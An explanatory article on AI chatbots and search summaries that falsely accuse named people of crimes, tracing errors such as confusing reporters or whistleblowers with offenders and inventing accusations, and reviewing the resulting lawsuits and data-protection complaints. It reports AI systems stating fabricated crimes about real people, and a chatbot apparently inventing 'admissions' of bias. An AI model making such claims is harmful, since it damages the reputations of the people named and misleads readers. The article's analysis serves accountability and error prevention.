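| Extraction | The plain text keeps "Nina Roth" but loses the layout that marked it as a byline |
| Retrieval | A search for her name finds hundreds of articles like this one and few pages about her |
| Reading | The model connects her with the theft but not with the act of writing about it |
| Answer | "Nina Roth stole €40,000 from a charity." |

Asking for facts about Roth makes the error more likely. The article has none apart from her byline, so the model may treat her as the person the article is about. If the web has 400 of her court reports and two pages about her life, 99.5 percent of the pages with her name are about somebody else's offence.

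Weber is at risk for a different reason. His name is in the same sentence as the theft, and only the verb "reported" shows that he was the whistleblower and not the thief. A model that links him to the theft but gets his role wrong will produce a false accusation against him, which is speaker-subject confusion.

A model can also state an accusation as fact. If Fink were still on trial, an accurate answer would be that prosecutors accuse him of theft and he denies it. Leaving out the prosecutors and the denial would present him as a thief. This error, called dropped attribution, can combine with the other one, so that the model reports an unproven charge against Fink as Weber's established guilt.

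In real cases, outsiders can see the published pages and the false answer, but rarely what the system retrieved or how the model used it. Most explanations of these cases are therefore inferences.

### Reporters, whistleblowers and namesakes

| Who | Actual position | What the AI wrote | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Bernklau | Reported on trials | He had committed such crimes himself | Speaker-subject confusion (inferred) |
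| Brian Hood | Exposed a bribery scandal | He went to prison for it | Speaker-subject confusion (inferred) |
| Jeffery Battle | Shares a name with a convicted man | He had the other man's sentence | Merged namesakes |
| Two Munich publishers | No connection with certain dubious firms | They worked with those firms and ran scams | Merged companies |
| Wolf River Electric | Says it was not part of a lawsuit against other solar firms | The state was suing it | Wrong subject |
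| Mark Walters | Not accused in a legal complaint | The complaint accused him of embezzlement | Invention |
| Robby Starbuck | Denies a long list of accusations | He had committed or faced charges for them | Invention (alleged) |

Hood was the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia. In 2023 his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct ChatGPT's claim that he was a convicted criminal, according to *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026). 報新聞, a Taiwanese outlet that also sells reputation management, published this review of five disputes. ChatGPT normally answered from its training at that time, so there was no retrieved page to compare with the answer. The likely explanation is that many texts mentioned his name near the bribery and the model did not retain what his role was.

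Battle, an American who works in aerospace, sued Microsoft in 2023. A summary in its Bing search engine had combined his biography with the prison sentence of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. It is fairly clear that the summary confused the two men, because each half of it was true of one of them. A judge sent the case to private arbitration in 2024, so no court has decided whether the summary was defamatory.

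The Munich case is better documented because the judgment describes the evidence in detail. According to the regional court, LG München I (2026), Google automatically suggested adding the German word for "scam" when users typed in the name of the publishers' online shop. Users who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places above its search results. The overview began with "yes" and linked the publishers to other firms and to subscription traps.

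The first source under the overview was a law firm's warning about a different business. It didn't mention the publishers, and none of the other linked pages connected them with that business. The model had apparently merged the companies after retrieving pages about both. The wording of the search probably contributed too, since the chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested also did much worse when a question contained a false detail.

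Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, claims that an AI Overview named it as a defendant in the state attorney general's lawsuit against several other solar companies (Mealey's, *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025)). If so, the overview applied a true statement about some companies to another. This error and the mergers fall outside the five types of speaker misattribution, because they don't involve the source's speaker. But they also make accurate words describe the wrong person or company.

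### Accusations with no source

The case of Walters, an American radio host and the best-known plaintiff, is a poor example of misattribution. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving a gun-rights organisation. According to 報新聞, ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Walters of embezzling the organisation's money as its treasurer. He had never been its treasurer, and the complaint contained no such accusation.

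Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, calls the allegation entirely fabricated. That seems right, because the version of ChatGPT Riehl used had a cutoff date before the lawsuit (*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman's blog). Walters was a media spokesperson for the organisation, which might explain why the model picked his name, but nobody has established this. Changing the name wouldn't have corrected the answer, since the complaint accused no one of the embezzlement, as far as the published accounts show.

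Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, is suing Google over 22 statements he says its AI made about him from August to October 2025. They include accusations of rape, a criminal record and a shooting. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) accepted his account as true only for a preliminary ruling. Some of the statements mention an ex-wife who doesn't exist, and Starbuck says the AI also made up its sources. Both details suggest that the AI invented the claims rather than confusing him with another real person.

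In a federal case in Illinois, a man alleges that an AI Overview said he had a drug conviction and was serving a life sentence for several murders (Mealey's, *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025)). The system could have confused him with someone of the same name, or it could have made the claims up.

Preventing these errors takes different checks depending on whether the answer has a known source. Comparing the answer with its sources can reveal that Weber reported a theft rather than committed it. If the answer has no known source, someone has to check whether one exists.

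### Where the cases stand

| Dispute | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | OpenAI won without a trial in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta, Delaware | The parties settled in August 2025 for an undisclosed sum |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | The judge refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026, without deciding the facts |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | A federal judge returned the case to the state court on 9 January 2026 |
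| Publishers v. Google, Munich | The court issued an interim order against Google on 28 May 2026 |
| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg | The court issued an interim order against xAI on 23 September 2025 |
| Hood and OpenAI, Australia | Hood had dropped his planned lawsuit by February 2024 |

The Minnesota ruling was purely procedural. Google had filed the necessary notice too late to have a federal court hear the case, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) explains. The Munich ruling wasn't final when Connor (2026) reported on it in June in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, and Google said it would appeal. None of the five disputes that 報新聞 followed had led to an award of damages by 15 November 2026. Those five did not include the two German cases, in which the plaintiffs wanted the statements stopped.

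These rulings come from different legal systems and different stages of a lawsuit, so they can't simply be tallied as wins and losses. Defamation law generally protects reputations against false statements. In Delaware, according to Adams, a plaintiff has to show that a statement was defamatory, referred to the plaintiff, reached a third party who would understand its defamatory meaning, and caused injury. A public figure in the United States also has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

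### Whether the answer is the company's own statement

Google's main defence in Munich was that it had only displayed other people's information automatically. German law is lenient with ordinary search engines for this reason. Their operators usually have to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because nobody could check every web page in advance and people couldn't use the web without search engines. Google wanted the same rule for AI Overviews.

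LG München I rejected this and held that the overview was Google's own statement. Google's AI had evaluated the results in its own words, arranged them under its own headings and advised readers what to do. It had also made claims that weren't on any of the linked pages. Unlike the operator of an ordinary search engine, Google could check the overview without contacting any website, by comparing it with the pages it was based on. The court added that people don't need AI Overviews to use the web.

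The judges' argument that matters most for misattribution is that if Google weren't responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue for a false claim that only a detailed check could expose. They couldn't sue the linked websites, because the claim had never appeared on them. Roth would be in the same position, since the newspaper that printed her article did nothing wrong.

Part of the judgment effectively concerns dropped attribution. Some of the overview's claims, such as that the publishers ignored written enquiries, may have come from negative customer reviews that Google pointed to. Because these claims could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, the court held that Google had to show they were probably true, and that a few anonymous reviews weren't enough. Google also couldn't argue that it had merely linked to other people's reviews, since it had turned them into statements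 of its own. The court had no reason to decide what would have happened if the overview had said "some reviewers complain that", but readers would then at least have known how weak the evidence was.

Google did win on two points. The court refused to prohibit a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector, because the claim wasn't damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers hadn't shown it to be false. It also refused to prohibit a claim about dubious sales methods that the text didn't state but readers might infer.

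Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case. A perfume brand objected to AI texts that recommended cheaper imitations, arguing that Google was responsible because it controlled the algorithms and the display (LG Berlin II, 2026). But the court held that Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising. The law firm SKW Schwarz notes in *KI Flash* (2026) that those texts largely matched the ordinary search results and linked each statement to its source, whereas the Munich overview had gone beyond its sources.

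The two rulings are compatible, especially since "use" of a trademark is a different legal question from making a false statement. They suggest that a company has a better defence if its summary stays close to its sources and shows clearly who said what. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood in the Munich case ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual, so the result of Google's appeal will matter.

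Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* reports that the Hamburg court prohibited xAI from spreading a false statement that its chatbot had posted from Grok's own account on X. A post under the chatbot's name looks even less like a search result than an overview does.

Whether an AI's output can be defamatory is still an open question in the United States. Adams didn't have to answer it because Google assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that such output can be.

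### Whether readers take it as fact

OpenAI won the Walters case partly because Riehl, who read the answer, had reason to doubt it. He knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, had seen several of OpenAI's warnings about it, and established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Based on this evidence, the court concluded that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact without trying to verify it.

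According to Goldman's blog, lawsuits of this kind have no future if such warnings are enough to defeat a claim. But the court was considering a journalist who distrusted the answer. A landlord or employer who looks up an applicant may know less about chatbots and have no complaint or court file to check the answer against.

In Starbuck's case, Adams declined to follow the Georgia ruling for two reasons. First, Delaware law doesn't require the person who read a statement to have believed it. Second, the Georgia court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, but nobody had yet shown the Delaware court what Google's warnings said, how prominent they were or who had seen them. Google may still win on this point once it produces that evidence.

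Google argued before the Munich regional court (LG München I) that readers know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can check the links. The court accepted that readers may know this, but held that the chance to check a false statement doesn't excuse it. German courts apply the same rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The judges also saw a tension in Google's argument, because an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check it against its links.

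According to the court, the Munich overview's own text contained no warning, so the ruling doesn't settle what effect a prominent one would have. There is some reason to expect little effect, since in the experiment with the stop and yield signs, telling people that an AI had written a summary didn't prevent the summary from distorting their memories. A warning that applies equally to every answer also wouldn't help readers identify which name is wrong.

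### Fault

The Georgia court's reasoning on fault is the strongest point in the companies' favour. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it could invent things. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company had been, and that nobody could then operate a language model. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. An expert for OpenAI described its efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading, and Walters didn't dispute the testimony.

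OpenAI had also argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) that Walters was a nationally known public figure. The court agreed, so he needed to prove actual malice as well, and he couldn't.

A future plaintiff could bring the evidence that Walters lacked. In a misattribution case, that evidence might concern software that compares each accusation in an answer with the cited pages before anyone sees the answer. The Munich judges assumed that Google could do this. It would be difficult at scale because even a good checker will produce many false alarms when real errors are rare. But a company could limit the strictest checks to answers that accuse a named person of a crime, and a false alarm would then only delay or shorten an answer.

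Prior complaints can also make fault easier to prove. Starbuck says he complained publicly about Google's chatbot in 2023 and 2024 and that a Google employee tried to help him but resigned. He also sent letters to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements dates from 14 August. Judge Adams hadn't seen the letters but found it possible that they identified the same false claims and that the people responsible at Google did nothing. At trial, Starbuck would need clear and convincing evidence that particular people at Google acted with actual malice.

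Some of Starbuck's other evidence is weaker. He says that Google's AI admitted to being deliberately biased against him and to giving 2,843,917 users false statements about him. Google objected that he was calling the AI unreliable while relying on what it said. At this early stage, the judge only had to consider whether the admissions could be true, and refused to rule them out. But a chatbot ordinarily has no access to other users' conversations or information about its developers' motives, so the admissions may be invented, like the accusations.

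Fault was irrelevant in Munich because the publishers asked for an order that Google stop, which a German court can grant without finding intent or negligence. The court would have had to find one or the other before awarding damages. Much of the apparent conflict between the Georgia and Munich rulings therefore comes from what the plaintiffs asked for.

### Damage

Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. That alone could have defeated his claim, and it makes his case a weak guide to how a court would treat someone who had lost a job because of a false statement.

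In a letter that accompanied its lawsuit, Wolf River Electric claimed a much larger loss, $24.7 million for 2024. It would have to prove both the figure and that the AI Overview caused the loss, and no court has yet examined either.

A person's losses are usually harder to count. An employer who reads that an applicant has a criminal record may not reply, and the applicant never learns why. Starbuck relies on distress instead, including fear that someone will attack him or his family over things he hasn't done. Adams accepted this as enough for the case to continue, even under the law of Starbuck's home state, Tennessee, where courts don't presume that defamation has caused harm.

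### Data-protection complaints

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. People can ask an organisation to correct or erase false data about them without proving that it caused damage. If the request fails, they can complain to a regulator, which costs less than a lawsuit.

The privacy organisation noyb has filed two such complaints about ChatGPT. The first, in 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers about the person but couldn't correct the date. The second, in 2025, was on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his sons. ChatGPT invented the murders, but its answer included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which made it more convincing. noyb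 argued that a general warning about errors doesn't satisfy the duty of accuracy.

A misattribution should breach that duty at least as clearly, because the person can point to an accurate article that contradicts the answer. Companies can't use this route, however. LG München I held that the GDPR didn't apply to the publishers because they weren't natural persons. The court also found that the EU's AI Act didn't help them, since it offers only a complaint to a supervisory authority and leaves other legal remedies unchanged.

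### Correction when every source is accurate

Someone who finds a false accusation on a website can ask the publisher to correct it, and search engines will eventually pick up the correction. Roth and Weber can't ask for a correction because the article about them is already right. Roth could ask the newspaper to remove her name from her work, but she would lose credit for it, and other copies would still have her byline.

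So the company that runs the AI has to make the correction, and the Munich publishers' experience suggests that reaching the company can be slow. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026 and also sent the letter by email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

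By the time of the ruling, the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious business that appears in similar contexts. This was a good correction, because the model had missed that distinction. But Google attributed the change to machine learning and didn't promise that the old text wouldn't return. LG München I therefore held that a risk of repetition remained and prohibited the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

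The variation between answers also makes it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. If a false accusation appears in 2 percent of answers, someone who asks the same question 50 times has a 36 percent chance of never seeing it. Even if they never see it, it could appear in response to other wordings, such as a search that adds "conviction" to the name.

報新聞 describes the usual ways to report an error. OpenAI has a privacy portal where people can ask it to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers, whether or not they have an account. They must explain what is wrong and prove their identity. OpenAI decides case by case, and a successful request affects only ChatGPT. Google lets users report a problem from a menu under the overview. The outlet sensibly recommends first saving a screenshot, the date and the exact question, because the answer may change by the next day.

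Companies can also block a name. Later versions of ChatGPT described Hood correctly, but an older version returned an error message when asked about him. Hood gave up his lawsuit mainly because of the cost, so this was the only remedy he obtained. A block stops the accusation, but it also hides all accurate information about the person and may affect others with the same name. This is a considerable loss for a journalist or a mayor, who needs the public to be able to find them.

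A more precise approach would be for the software to omit any claim that someone committed an offence unless a passage identifies that person as the offender. The article about the charity would support such a claim about Fink, but not about Roth or Weber. The rule would also stop accusations that have no source, such as the one against Walters. It wouldn't protect Battle unless the software also compared details such as age and occupation, because a passage described the conviction of a man with almost the same name.
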